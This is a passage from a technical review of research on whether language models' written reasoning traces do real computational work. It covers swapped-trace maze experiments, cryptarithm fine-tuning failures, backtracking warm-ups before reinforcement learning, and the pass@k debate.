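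The trace may provide extra computation. Each token the model writes takes another forward pass, and later tokens can draw on activations from earlier passes, so the network could be working on one maze while it writes about another. But a result computed in the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a written token, and the tokens of an irrelevant trace carry no such results. The extra passes therefore let the network do more work in parallel, but not carry out a longer chain of dependent steps.

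Experiments with filler text fit this account. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which repeated filler tokens did almost as well as a chain of thought on 3SUM. The task is to find three numbers with a given sum, and a network can split it into parts and compute them in parallel. Filler did not replace a chain of thought in which each step depends on the previous one.

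However, writing more does not by itself improve a model's score. When Li and colleagues deleted 67 per cent of the steps from their traces, the model trained on them wrote nine times as much as the original model and used 45 times as many words like "wait", but scored three points lower. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025), a study of shortest-path problems, found that training on intermediate steps generally helped but that longer traces were not always better.

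Trace length also often fails to match the difficulty of the maze. For the model trained on correct Wilson traces, the rank correlation between its trace lengths and those of A* was 0.98 on Wilson mazes but 0.02 on random-wall mazes. Given 100 grids in which the start and goal were in open space, the model solved only five, and in many of its failures it ran past its 32,000-token limit. *Performative Thinking?* (2025), a companion paper, concludes that length and difficulty are only loosely correlated. This is evidence against the idea that the model adjusts its computation to the difficulty of the maze, but a fixed amount of extra computation could still help.

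The other explanation is that the traces help during training and do nothing at inference. Thousands of tokens about other mazes could act as regularisation, a change to training that keeps a model from memorising its examples. They would also give the model practice with coordinates, neighbouring cells and walls, which a solutions-only model has to learn from the routes. If that is the main benefit, swapped traces should help a model that starts from random weights with limited data, and do little for one that already has the background. The results for Qwen3-8B fit this prediction.

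So do the results that Puduppully and colleagues obtained with iGSM, a set of computer-generated school mathematics problems. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of organs per animal and animals per marsh, and a program can check every step of a solution. They trained models with 124 million parameters from random weights, but generated new problems throughout, about 51 million in all. These are the percentages of correct answers, by the number of operations needed:

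| Training text | 4 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| Swapped traces | 100.0 | 66.4 | 29.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 100.0 | 84.6 | 48.9 | 24.7 | 17.7 |

Training covered problems with up to 15 operations. Always answering zero would score about 15 per cent, and the models without useful traces do little better than that at the right of the table. Puduppully and colleagues stress that the model trained on swapped traces still answered 82 per cent of the problems in the training range, most of which are short. But a model that wrote no trace answered 88 per cent, so the swapped traces slightly reduced accuracy. Perhaps there were already enough training problems that irrelevant text had no useful regularising effect.

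Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that swapped traces did better in mazes because a new kind of maze changes the layout within a grid of the same size, whereas a longer iGSM problem needs more steps in sequence. This explains why the swapped model fails on long problems, but not why training on swapped traces beats training on solutions alone in one setting and does worse in the other. To test whether the trace helps during training or when the model writes it out, they could have the swapped model give the route without writing a trace first. If it still succeeded, the benefit would have come from training. They report neither this test nor a model trained on filler of the same length.

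### Unnecessary is not the same as unused

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) draw on the maze experiments and related work to argue that there is little evidence that the text before an answer is a record of thought. They argue that reading it that way gives users false confidence and leads researchers into unproductive work. They also cite question-answering experiments in which models fine-tuned on incorrect traces with correct answers did better than models fine-tuned on correct traces. They allow that a trace can have a meaning people can read, but deny that it must.

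They suggest instead that a trace works like an addition to the prompt. Adding some text A to a task T may make the model more likely to solve T, and training teaches the model to write such texts, which need not make sense to a person. This framing is useful, but it is also compatible with the trace being a written search. On the Countdown puzzle, the line 5×11=55 makes the right answer more likely because it is a correct step.

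The swapped-trace experiment shows that a model can learn to solve mazes without a relevant trace. It doesn't show that a model trained on relevant traces ignores them, because the researchers trained a new model on the irrelevant traces from the start, and each model may have learned its own way of finding the route. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the experiment as replacing a model's correct traces with irrelevant ones, which could wrongly suggest that the change had no effect on a single model.

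The model trained on correct traces probably did use them. On Wilson mazes, 97.7 per cent of its correct routes came with a valid trace. For the two models trained on correct traces, the figure was above 85 per cent in all but one case across the kinds of maze they could solve. A single bad line makes a trace count as invalid, so 100 per cent is a severe standard, though Valmeekam and colleagues emphasise that the models fall short of it.

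The routes that follow invalid traces are more informative. If the model were finding its route internally, it should often get the route right even when the trace is invalid. On Wilson mazes, only about 2 per cent of its responses combined an invalid trace with a correct route, while 20 per cent ended in a wrong route. The swapped model reached the correct route after an invalid trace 83 per cent of the time. We would expect these results if the first model depended on its trace and the swapped model did not, but they aren't proof, because a hard maze could cause errors in both the trace and the route.

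A correct answer may come from the trace even when the trace is invalid. In the iGSM experiments, the model trained on correct traces got 2,376 of the 4,096 hardest problems right, and 750 of those answers (31.6 per cent) followed an invalid trace. In about half of the 750, a step used the wrong quantity but the arithmetic in the trace still led to the correct answer, usually because the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or because a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Most of the other invalid traces were malformed, so the program could not follow them to the end.

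A trace can also help when only part of it is intact. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces in which they had scrambled the tokens of the first 10 per cent of sentences. The model never wrote a valid trace, but its accuracy at 15 operations was 98.5 per cent, matching the model trained on clean traces. Solutions start from numbers stated in the problem, so the model could probably look up most of what the scrambling removed. When they scrambled the first 30 per cent, accuracy at 15 operations fell to 74.9 per cent, still three times that of the model without a trace. Both models' traces were as invalid as the swapped ones by the checker's standard.

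In Quanta Magazine, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses the critical papers of summer 2025 and maintains that his company's model reasons as a person would. He objects specifically to a paper from Apple, whose results he attributes to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. His explanation does not address the swapped-trace result, which came from models that the researchers trained themselves. A more direct test would be to change one line of a trace while a model trained on correct traces is writing it, and see whether the route changes too.

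## A puzzle on which models copied the form of a search without its logic

The maze models trained on swapped traces wrote invalid searches but still found the right route. A model that Puduppully and colleagues trained on swapped traces also correctly said how many bones a shark has after writing about canned peas. By contrast, in Patel's *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), models fine-tuned on the right searches wrote lines of correct arithmetic but drew the wrong conclusions from them and almost never solved the puzzle.

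The puzzles come from a 2026 competition that the chip company NVIDIA ran on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. All entrants fine-tuned the same model, Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3.5 billion of them for each token. They could train only a low-rank adapter, a limited set of weights added to the original ones. At test time the model had 7,680 tokens per puzzle, always chose the most likely next token and could not call other programs.

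Patel wrote a solver for each of the nine puzzle types, turned its steps into text on newly generated puzzles, and fine-tuned the model on that text. The tests used competition puzzles held back from training. Two of the puzzle families come in two versions. In one version, the operator in the question also appears in the examples. In the other it is new, so its meaning is a guess. These are the percentages of correct answers:

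| Puzzle | Before fine-tuning | Solver | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals | 95.9 | 100 | about 100 |
| Unit conversion | 74.5 | 100 | about 100 |
| Falling objects | 58.5 | 100 | about 100 |
| Substitution cipher | 30.6 | 100 | about 99 |
| Bit manipulation | 8.0 | 98.9 | 67.8 |
| Equations, familiar operator | 28.7 | 95.1 | 83 |
| Equations, new operator | 3.7 | 20.6 | 18 |
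| Cryptarithm, familiar operator | 0.3 | 71 | 1–7 |
| Cryptarithm, new operator | 0.0 | 59 | 2 |

### Digits hidden behind symbols

A cryptarithm puzzle gives a few equations in which arbitrary symbols replace the digits and operators. For example, with letters for the digits, AB ★ CD = EF could mean 12+35=47, 98−23=75, or many other equations. The operator might also be less familiar, such as taking the greatest common divisor or joining the two numbers together, and some puzzles write every number backwards. Each symbol keeps its meaning throughout a puzzle, so the solver needs one assignment of digits and operations that satisfies all the equations.

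Patel's program assigns digits one symbol at a time and backtracks when an equation can no longer hold. It collects up to 3,000 consistent assignments and returns the answer with the most support among them. It answers 71 per cent of the familiar-operator puzzles. Most of its failures occur because the examples leave about 26 per cent of the puzzles ambiguous, not because the search fails. Backtracking is essential, since a version that drew only forced conclusions and never tried out a digit could solve just 1 of 659 puzzles.

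Patel designed eleven ways to write out this search in words. Some narrated the backtracking in full, some kept a running count of attempts, and others restated the evidence for each elimination. Every design tested scored between 1 and 7 per cent on about 100 puzzles. The share of attempts that hit the token limit ranged from 1 to 87 per cent, but accuracy did not change to match, so running out of tokens was not the main reason for failure. The limit did restrict the traces, though, since a search through thousands of assignments would not fit.

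Reinforcement learning did not help either, because the model had almost no successes to learn from. Even with 32 attempts at each puzzle and no token limit, it solved only 5 of 40. Patel argues that the model can recognise the right assignment, since a ranking of candidates put the correct one in the top eight on 71 per cent of puzzles. That figure is hard to reconcile with only 5 solved puzzles out of 40, unless something other than the model supplied most of the candidates.

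### Correct arithmetic and wrong verdicts

In one line of output, for example, a trained model ruled out multiplication, the correct operation, even though it had just calculated a matching digit. The second number and the result both ended in 4, so the model multiplied 4 by each possible last digit of the first number. It correctly wrote that 3×4 ends in 2, 5×4 in 0 and 6×4 in 4, continued to 9×4, and then concluded that none of them matched.

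Patel checked whether each line in 100 of the model's texts copied the symbols correctly, calculated correctly and reached a verdict that followed from its own numbers. On the main types of elimination line, the arithmetic was right 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but the verdicts were right only 16 to 57 per cent of the time. Those verdict figures come from the abstract, and the highest figure in the detailed results is 51. The most common type, with 390 examples, lists last digits and rejects a candidate because none matches. Its arithmetic was always right, but only 35 per cent of the rejections were justified. In half of the texts, the first false line came within about 550 tokens.

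These errors matter more than the invalid lines in the maze traces did, because the model has no other way to reach the answer. If it rejects the right operation early and never returns to it, no later line can lead to a solution.

### How the loss can hide the failure

Meanwhile, the training loss fell almost to zero, reaching about 0.001 per token in one of the cryptarithm runs. Patel's explanation is that a solver's verdicts are always correct, so "none matches" appears in the training traces only where nothing matches. With teacher forcing, the model can learn the phrase as a fixed ending for such lines without learning to make the comparison. When it writes its own lines, it adds the same ending whether or not anything matches.

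This doesn't explain why the model got the arithmetic right, since the solver's arithmetic is always correct too. One likely difference is that the model could already do simple arithmetic before fine-tuning. Another is that the verdicts may have been predictable from something other than the evidence. Suppose a verdict comes every 50 tokens. Even if the verdicts accounted for the entire loss of 0.001 per token, each would contribute only 0.05, which means the model gave the right verdict a probability of about 95 per cent. The model must therefore have predicted the verdicts in its training traces very well.

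The model may have memorised its training traces, since each run used fewer than 4,000 and showed them at least twice. Or it may have relied on how far the list of attempts ran. In Patel's example of a well-written line, the solver tries 6, finds that 6×4 ends in 4, and stops there, keeping the 6. If the training traces generally stopped at the first match, a list that ran on to 9×4 would always have ended in a rejection. A model that continued past the match by mistake would then probably write that nothing matched. Patel did not test either possibility.

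Patel recommends that each verdict restate the evidence for it, but a design that did this scored no better than the others.

### Giving the model the key

To test whether the need to search caused the failure, Patel put the cipher key, which lists the digit behind each symbol, into the prompt and fine-tuned the model again. Accuracy rose from 3 per cent without the key to 57 per cent, or 24 of 42 puzzles, with all of it. Half the key brought only 2 of 42. (No score on 42 puzzles rounds to 3 per cent, so that figure probably comes from an earlier run.)

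The gain from the full key is far too large to be chance. The experiment supports the conclusion that the model fails at finding the hidden digits. Patel concludes more broadly that a model can learn a puzzle from written steps only if those steps lead forward to the answer without backtracking. The experiment does not establish this, because the key also shortens the work and removes many of the elimination lines on which the model went wrong.

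Even with the key, the model still has to find out by trial and error what each operator means, as it does in the equation puzzles with visible digits. Patel's solver for those puzzles tries operations in order of frequency until one fits all the examples, and the model fine-tuned on its steps scored 83 per cent. That score comes from only 18 puzzles, but it suggests that a model can learn to try and reject candidates when there are few of them and each can be judged separately.

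The result for half the key is harder to interpret. Revealing that much cuts the possible digit assignments from as many as 3.6 million to at most 120, yet accuracy barely moved. Patel takes this to mean that the model fails again if any search remains. However, the test is small, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 to 16 per cent. The model also still has to consider each assignment in combination with the unknown operations.

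### Other models and other entrants

Patel first suspected Nemotron's architecture. Most of its layers compress the preceding text into a state of fixed size, which could make it hard to keep track of a search. But three models with different architectures did similarly poorly on 100 puzzles after fine-tuning on the same traces. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1 per cent, Qwen3.5-4B 4 per cent and gpt-oss-20b 1 per cent. The architecture is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

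The claim that the limit extends to models with 671 billion parameters has much weaker support. It is based on 20 puzzles given to DeepSeek-V3.1, which was not fine-tuned and solved one. A Nemotron model with 120 billion parameters solved none, but it ran out of tokens every time. These results don't show whether a large model could learn the search from traces, or solve the puzzles if it had more tokens.

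Patel also ran each training condition only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. All the fine-tuned models used low-rank adapters. Training all the weights, as in the Countdown experiments, might give a different result.

The competition's leaderboard offers some outside support. The median score among 4,355 teams was 0.85, the same as Patel's, and only 66 teams scored above 0.87. Patel sees this as a sign that hardly anyone solved cryptarithm. But many teams may have reached the same score because they started from the same method. According to NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard*, later solutions built on one entrant's openly published method, which also scored 0.85.

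### Learning from its own searches

In the bit-manipulation puzzle, the model sees seven to ten strings of eight bits, each with a transformed version, and has to apply the same transformation to a new string. The transformation combines up to three shifted or rotated copies of the input. After fine-tuning on Patel's hand-written traces for this puzzle, the model scored about 5 or 6 per cent, down from 8 per cent before.

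Patel blames the way people write such traces. The writer already knows the rule and states it where the model would need to search for it. *Answer-conditioned* chains, which a model writes after seeing the answer, have a similar fault. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training on them lowered scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 16.2 percentage points compared with training on chains written without the answer in an otherwise identical procedure. Most of the drop came from chains that stated the answer early instead of deriving it.

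Training on the model's own successful attempts worked better. Patel used STaR, the self-training method applied in Stream of Search, starting from a version that solved 52.6 per cent of 500 test puzzles. Accuracy rose to 65.6 per cent after one round and 67.8 per cent after two. Patel thinks the model can carry out these searches because it wrote them itself.

Shorter texts could explain just as much of the gain in accuracy, because the model may have improved mainly by finishing more often. The share of attempts that ran out of tokens fell from 18.6 to 0.2 per cent, while accuracy rose by 15 points. Most of the improvement over the original accuracy of 8 per cent had also come before this stage.

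Another team in the competition scored much higher with traces from a solver. *Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery* reports 96.1 per cent on 1,602 bit-manipulation puzzles, with the same base model and contest rules. On puzzles whose rules combine three copies of the input, its model scored 94 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for Patel's.

The team's solver compares examples with nearly identical inputs but different outputs. The difference between the inputs must explain the difference between the outputs, so each comparison produces a short list of shifts or rotations, at least one of which belongs in the rule. The solver tries the shift or rotation that appears on the most lists, checks the resulting rule against every example, and backtracks if two examples contradict each other. Nearly half of the model's 62 errors came from running out of tokens.

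This result contradicts Patel's claim that only a model's own searches transfer. But the paper doesn't explain how the model learned to produce the outcome of each check itself. The team left these outcomes out of the training loss, as if an outside program had supplied them, but competition entries could not call outside programs.

### A catalogue in place of most of the search

The winning team scored 0.92 by having the model memorise much of the work in advance. For cryptarithm, the team used the pattern of repeated symbols in an equation, which can reveal a lot about the digits even though the symbols themselves are arbitrary. The pattern ABCCCDD, for example, means that AB and CC combine to give CDD. If the operation is ordinary addition, only 89+11=100 fits.

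The team computed the possible operations and digits for 4,205 such patterns and trained the model until it could recall them. At test time, the model writes out the candidates for each equation, starts with the equation that has the fewest, and checks those candidates against the other equations. This avoids searching through as many as 10!×24³ (about 50 billion) combinations of digits and operations. For bit manipulation, the team had the model memorise 5,238 valid transformations.

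Patel doesn't give the winner's accuracy on cryptarithms alone, but we can estimate a minimum. If the winning model had matched Patel's solvers on all the other puzzle types and failed every cryptarithm, it would have scored just under 0.90. Cryptarithms make up 8.6 per cent of the test, so the model probably solved at least a quarter of them. NVIDIA reports that the second- and third-placed entries also separated what the model should memorise from what it should work out.

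Patel concludes that memorisation and verification transfer to a model but search does not. The winning model's trace still contains a depth-first search, in which the model tries recalled candidates and drops those that conflict with another equation. The catalogue makes this search small enough for the model to carry out in writing.

### Why Countdown was different

In Stream of Search, a much smaller model learned to write out searches and solved about half of its Countdown puzzles. No experiment has compared the two puzzles under the same training conditions, so any explanation of the difference is an inference.

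The amount of training may account for much of it. The Countdown model was trained on 500,000 traces over 50,000 steps. Patel's cryptarithm runs used 719 to 3,695 traces and at most 230 steps. Pretraining gave Nemotron an advantage, but little of its training involved this kind of elimination. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* describes a similar problem with a Countdown-like puzzle. A model trained directly on A* traces made arithmetic errors, wrote inconsistent states and repeated operations, although its training loss looked stable. The researchers then added an earlier stage of training on random explorations with valid steps, and the final model's steps were highly accurate. Patel lists no such stage among the eleven designs.

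Mistakes are also harder to recover from in cryptarithm. A Countdown puzzle often has several solutions, so a model that wrongly abandons one branch may still succeed on another. In cryptarithm, rejecting one correct digit or operation can rule out the only consistent assignment. A model also can't use cryptarithm's symbols to guess what to try first, as it can with the sizes of Countdown's numbers.

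Keeping track of the search is probably also harder in a cryptarithm. A Countdown trace restates the available numbers after each return, while a cryptarithm solver has to remember which digits it has assigned, what each operator might mean and which combinations it has already tried. When Patel's traces described the backtracking step by step, the trained models looped until they ran out of tokens on 64 to 72 per cent of puzzles. But a failure of memory can't explain the line about 6×4, because the model had both the target and the matching digit available there.

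The fine-tuned model can learn elimination. In the substitution-cipher puzzle, Patel's solver rules out words that conflict with known letters until only one remains, and the model learned this almost perfectly. It chose from a fixed vocabulary of 77 words and never needed to backtrack. Training on far more cryptarithm traces, starting with puzzles that hide only two or three digits, would help show whether the obstacle is backtracking or too little training. NVIDIA mentions an entrant who trained a model on the cryptarithm search itself, including contradictions and backtracking, but gives no score for it.

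## What reinforcement learning adds after training on traces

Reinforcement learning did not help Patel's model with cryptarithms, because the model found almost no correct answers for the training to reinforce. Developers often avoid this problem by training in two stages. They first fine-tune the model on a modest number of traces, which they call a warm-up or cold start. Then they apply RLVR to a model that at least sometimes writes the kind of text they want.

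GRPO shows why the starting point matters. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and attempt i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

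The reward applies to the whole text. On the example puzzle, an attempt that tries 9×5, abandons it and reaches 48 through 5×11 gets credit for the dead end and the return as well as for the solution. Successful attempts thus act much like SFT examples, and a warm-up can change the result by changing which ones the model finds. (PPO, an older method, has a second network estimate the expected reward instead of taking a group average.)

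### How many wrong turns to put in the warm-up

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the number of backtracks in the warm-up. They took the path to each puzzle's solution and inserted a chosen number of wrong branches, each followed by a return to the last correct step. The traces in Stream of Search, by contrast, recorded what a solver actually did. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format.

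They used three puzzles. ARC-1D shows a few rows of coloured cells before and after a transformation, and the model has to apply the same transformation to a new row. The Countdown puzzles had four to six numbers, and the Sudoku boards had 30 to 60 empty cells. These are the percentages solved in one attempt after both stages:

| Puzzle | Model | No backtracks | 1 | 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 3 (Sudoku: 10) |
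|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-1D | Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| ARC-1D | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| ARC-1D | Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.2-3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
| Countdown | Qwen3.5-2B | 35.2 | 47.6 | 32.1 | 29.3 |
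| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku | Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Sudoku | Llama-3.2-3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

A warm-up with one backtrack worked best on Countdown for all four models, including Qwen3.5-2B, which Cai and colleagues added later to test a newer model. On ARC-1D, every model did best after a warm-up on finished solutions. On Sudoku, the Qwen models did best with five backtracks and Llama with ten, although Llama's scores with one, five and ten are too close to rank. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved no Sudoku boards with one backtrack, 28.9 per cent with five and none with ten. Unstable training seems a more likely cause of this pattern than the number of backtracks. This model's Sudoku outputs after the backtracking warm-ups also averaged over 7,000 tokens, close to the highest limit used (8,000), so some attempts probably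 hit the limit before finishing.

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need more backtracks in the warm-up. Three types of puzzle are not much evidence for a trend, and two of them were about equally hard for the untrained 3-billion-parameter model, which solved 1.8 per cent of the ARC-1D puzzles and 0.4 per cent of the Countdown ones. The content of the traces may matter as much as difficulty. The ARC-1D traces describe transformations from a small hand-made set, so a model can learn the set from finished solutions without practising any search. Reinforcement learning brought the model to 90.1 per cent on ARC-1D after a warm-up on finished solutions, but to only 23.4 per cent with no warm-up.

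On Countdown, the same model reached 47.9 per cent with reinforcement learning alone but only 38.9 per cent when a warm-up on finished solutions came first. Without a warm-up, it sometimes tried again after getting a wrong total, usually by redoing the whole calculation. The warm-up may have removed this behaviour before reinforcement learning could strengthen it, much as SFT on shortest paths makes Wei and Kim's model worse at returning to the fork. This doesn't explain why a warm-up on traces with three backtracks also led to worse results than no warm-up.

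The warm-up worked best with one backtrack per example, but the model trained this way must have learned during reinforcement learning to backtrack many times. After training, it wrote about 796 tokens per Countdown puzzle, whereas a sample warm-up trace with one backtrack has only a few short lines. The model trained on finished solutions wrote about 109 tokens, so the two models' scores of 69.7 and 38.9 per cent reflect different amounts of computation. But length alone can't explain the scores, because the models that had seen two and three backtracks wrote 883 and 745 tokens and did worse than the one-backtrack model.

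Cai and colleagues also ran a small test on MATH with a 500-million-parameter Qwen model. The model's final score was 25.74 per cent when the warm-up solutions each included an error and a recovery from it, compared with 20.78 per cent when it warmed up on the dataset's own solutions. However, a much larger model had rewritten the solutions to add the errors, and its clearer or fuller explanations may account for some of the gain.

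### Wrong answers and shuffled answers

A warm-up can help even when its answers are wrong. Cai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate model on each of eight puzzle types, collected its attempts at new problems, and sorted them into right and wrong. They then started again from the original model, with either the right or the wrong attempts as the warm-up. On nearly every puzzle type, the wrong attempts changed the final score in the same direction as the right ones. On Countdown, the two warm-ups brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 37.5 and 40.5 per cent.

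By contrast, reinforcement learning made almost no progress after the model was trained on a shuffled version of the best backtracking traces, in which each problem had the trace and answer from another problem. One Countdown output included a few calculations, a single backtrack, and a claim to have found the solution, but the final expression used 36 twice and did not match the earlier steps.

This can be reconciled with the swapped-trace experiments, in which models learned to solve mazes from traces of other mazes. Those researchers moved only the trace and left the correct route with its maze, so the training still taught the model how the answer depends on the problem. Cai and colleagues moved the answer as well, which taught the model to produce an answer unrelated to the question. Such a model almost never succeeds, so reinforcement learning has almost no successes to reinforce. Training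 on a wrong attempt at the right problem is less damaging, because the attempt still uses the given numbers and aims for the given target.

### Four reasoning habits

Some models do not need training on traces before reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained the base models Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama only about 30.

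Another language model counted four habits in the outputs: verification (checking results), backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before any training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. Qwen's scores rose as it began to verify and backtrack more. Later in training, it often stopped commenting on its results and tried one combination after another.

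Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so the researchers tested the explanation by teaching Llama the habits. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions, some using only backtracking and others combining it with one or all of the other habits. After fine-tuning on 1,000 of these solutions and the same reinforcement learning, Llama did about as well as Qwen. It did equally well when the solutions showed the habits but ended in wrong answers. When the researchers removed the reasoning or replaced it with meaningless tokens of the same length, Llama's accuracy stayed at 30 to 35 per cent.

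The meaningless tokens show that length alone is not enough, but they also lack arithmetic. To isolate the effect of backtracking, the warm-up needs ordinary worked steps without backtracking, as in Cai and colleagues' finished solutions. The instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model reached 37.6 per cent after finished solutions and 63.0 per cent after solutions with one backtrack. The two studies used different puzzles and training settings, but together their results are strong evidence that examples of backtracking help reinforcement learning on Countdown. They don't show whether verification would work without backtracking, because every set of habits that Gandhi and colleagues tested included backtracking.

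Gandhi and colleagues also tried to teach the habits through more general text. They found that verification and backtracking were rare in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages. They then made two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four habits and one with few of them. After reinforcement learning, Llama matched Qwen if it had first trained on the rich set, but improved little if it had trained on the other, so the habits must have carried over from general mathematics to Countdown. But a larger Qwen model had rewritten the documents, with instructions to include the habits in the rich set, so Llama may have learned them partly from Qwen.

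### Turning search trees into mathematical prose

Mathematics problems have no simple solver whose steps a program could record. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRO*, therefore used a language model to build search trees and turned them into prose. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct proposed eight possible next steps at a time and completed the solution 16 times from each. The share of correct answers gave the step its initial value. To decide which part of the tree to extend, Monte Carlo tree search chose the step a from state S with the highest

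Q(S,a) + c × π(a|S) × √N(S) / (1 + N(S,a))

Q is the step's average value so far, π is the probability the model gives it, N(S) and N(S,a) count visits to the state and to the step, and c is 1. The first term favours steps that have led to correct answers, and the second favours likely steps that the search has rarely tried.

A program then selected one branch with a correct answer and up to two with different wrong answers. It joined them so that the text follows a wrong branch, returns to an earlier step and then reaches the correct answer. The language model rewrote the sequence as continuous prose, with a fixed expression of doubt before each return. The same expression appears at points where the work is correct, followed by a sentence confirming this, so the expression alone doesn't predict whether the work is correct. Patel's cryptarithm traces may have contained a cue that did predict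 this.

This produced 36,100 training texts, about a third of them without backtracking. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on them and then applied a version of GRPO. For comparison, they trained a second model in the same way on the same number of direct solutions from the same trees. These are the percentages of problems solved in one attempt on three mathematics benchmarks:

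| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.8 | 37.5 | 10.0 |
| Direct solutions | 65.8 | 45.2 | 16.7 |
| Search texts | 69.6 | 51.9 | 13.3 |
| Direct solutions, then reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 60.5 | 27.1 |
| Search texts, then reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 64.4 | 30.0 |

(Another table in the paper gives 16.3 rather than 13.3 per cent for the search texts on AIME, which would make the two warm-ups about equal there.)

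The model trained on search texts scored higher on all three benchmarks, but only by two to four points. Reinforcement learning and training on direct solutions account for about 86 per cent of the improvement over the original model. The gap on AIME is less than one of the test's 30 problems, although the researchers averaged 16 attempts at each. Examples of backtracking helped much less here than on Countdown, where a single backtrack per example added 21 to 31 points for models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model may need less help, and it may also have begun to correct itself during reinforcement learning without seeing any search texts.

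Kim and colleagues also report that the search-trained model backtracked more as training went on, and that the number of backtracks correlated with its scores across checkpoints (0.82 to 0.85). They take this as a strong sign that frequent backtracking helps. But anything that increases steadily during training will correlate with a score that also increases, so the comparison with direct solutions is better evidence.

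### Creating search or selecting it

In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, after Llama had learned four habits in a warm-up, reinforcement learning made it verify and backtrack more, but set fewer subgoals and do less backward chaining. Reinforcement learning seems to have selected among behaviours the model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a similar but broader argument based on pass@k. According to the summary of their work in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026), a model trained with RLVR does better than its base model when each has only a few attempts, but worse when both have many. This suggests that the base model could already solve the problems that the trained model solves.

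Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. Training raises the chance on the easier problem to 90 per cent and lowers the chance on the harder one to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model can solve only the easier one.

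Solving a problem at least once in many attempts doesn't necessarily show ability, though. At least four of the 1,152 paths in the example Countdown puzzle reach 48, so a program that picked paths at random would have at least a 59 per cent chance of solving it within 256 attempts. A high pass@256 can therefore reflect a good deal of luck, and it overstates what the base model can do when nobody checks its answers.

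Pass@k also measures which problems a model can solve, not how it solves them. A model that writes out a search can try and check ten candidates in one attempt. Reinforcement learning could therefore teach a model to search, and raise its pass@1 to the base model's pass@10, without making any new problem solvable.

The argument applies to reinforcement learning, but a warm-up on traces beforehand can add what the base model lacks. On Sudoku, Cai and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model solved nothing with reinforcement learning alone. Its reward stayed at 0.1, so it had learned only the answer format. When the warm-up examples contained five backtracks each, it solved 28.9 per cent of the puzzles. In self-training experiments by Moon and colleagues, the model likewise could solve many more puzzles only after its training included correct steps that it had not found itself.

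Qin and colleagues conclude, by contrast, that reinforcement learning let their written-search model discover new and efficient strategies, because the model went on to solve more puzzles than the solver it had copied. But it could have surpassed the solver by selecting from searches that it already wrote occasionally.

Theoretical results also leave the question open. Matsutani and colleagues cite a proof that a model trained with RLVR can't produce any text to which its base model gives zero probability. Language models normally give every possible text at least a tiny probability, so the proof rules out very little. In practice, RLVR is limited by which attempts the model samples during training.

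*Beyond Markovian* (2026) questions whether ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model any reason to explore while it is answering. In the standard theory, the choice of step depends only on the current state, so a model gains nothing by returning to the same state with more context, and exploration is useful only during training. The paper instead proposes Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, in which the model is uncertain about the task and can benefit from information in failed attempts. However, Wei and Kim's theorems show that ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen backtracking even in a model without memory, if the model already backtracks by chance and doing so shortens its attempts.

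### Fewer kinds of solution, or more

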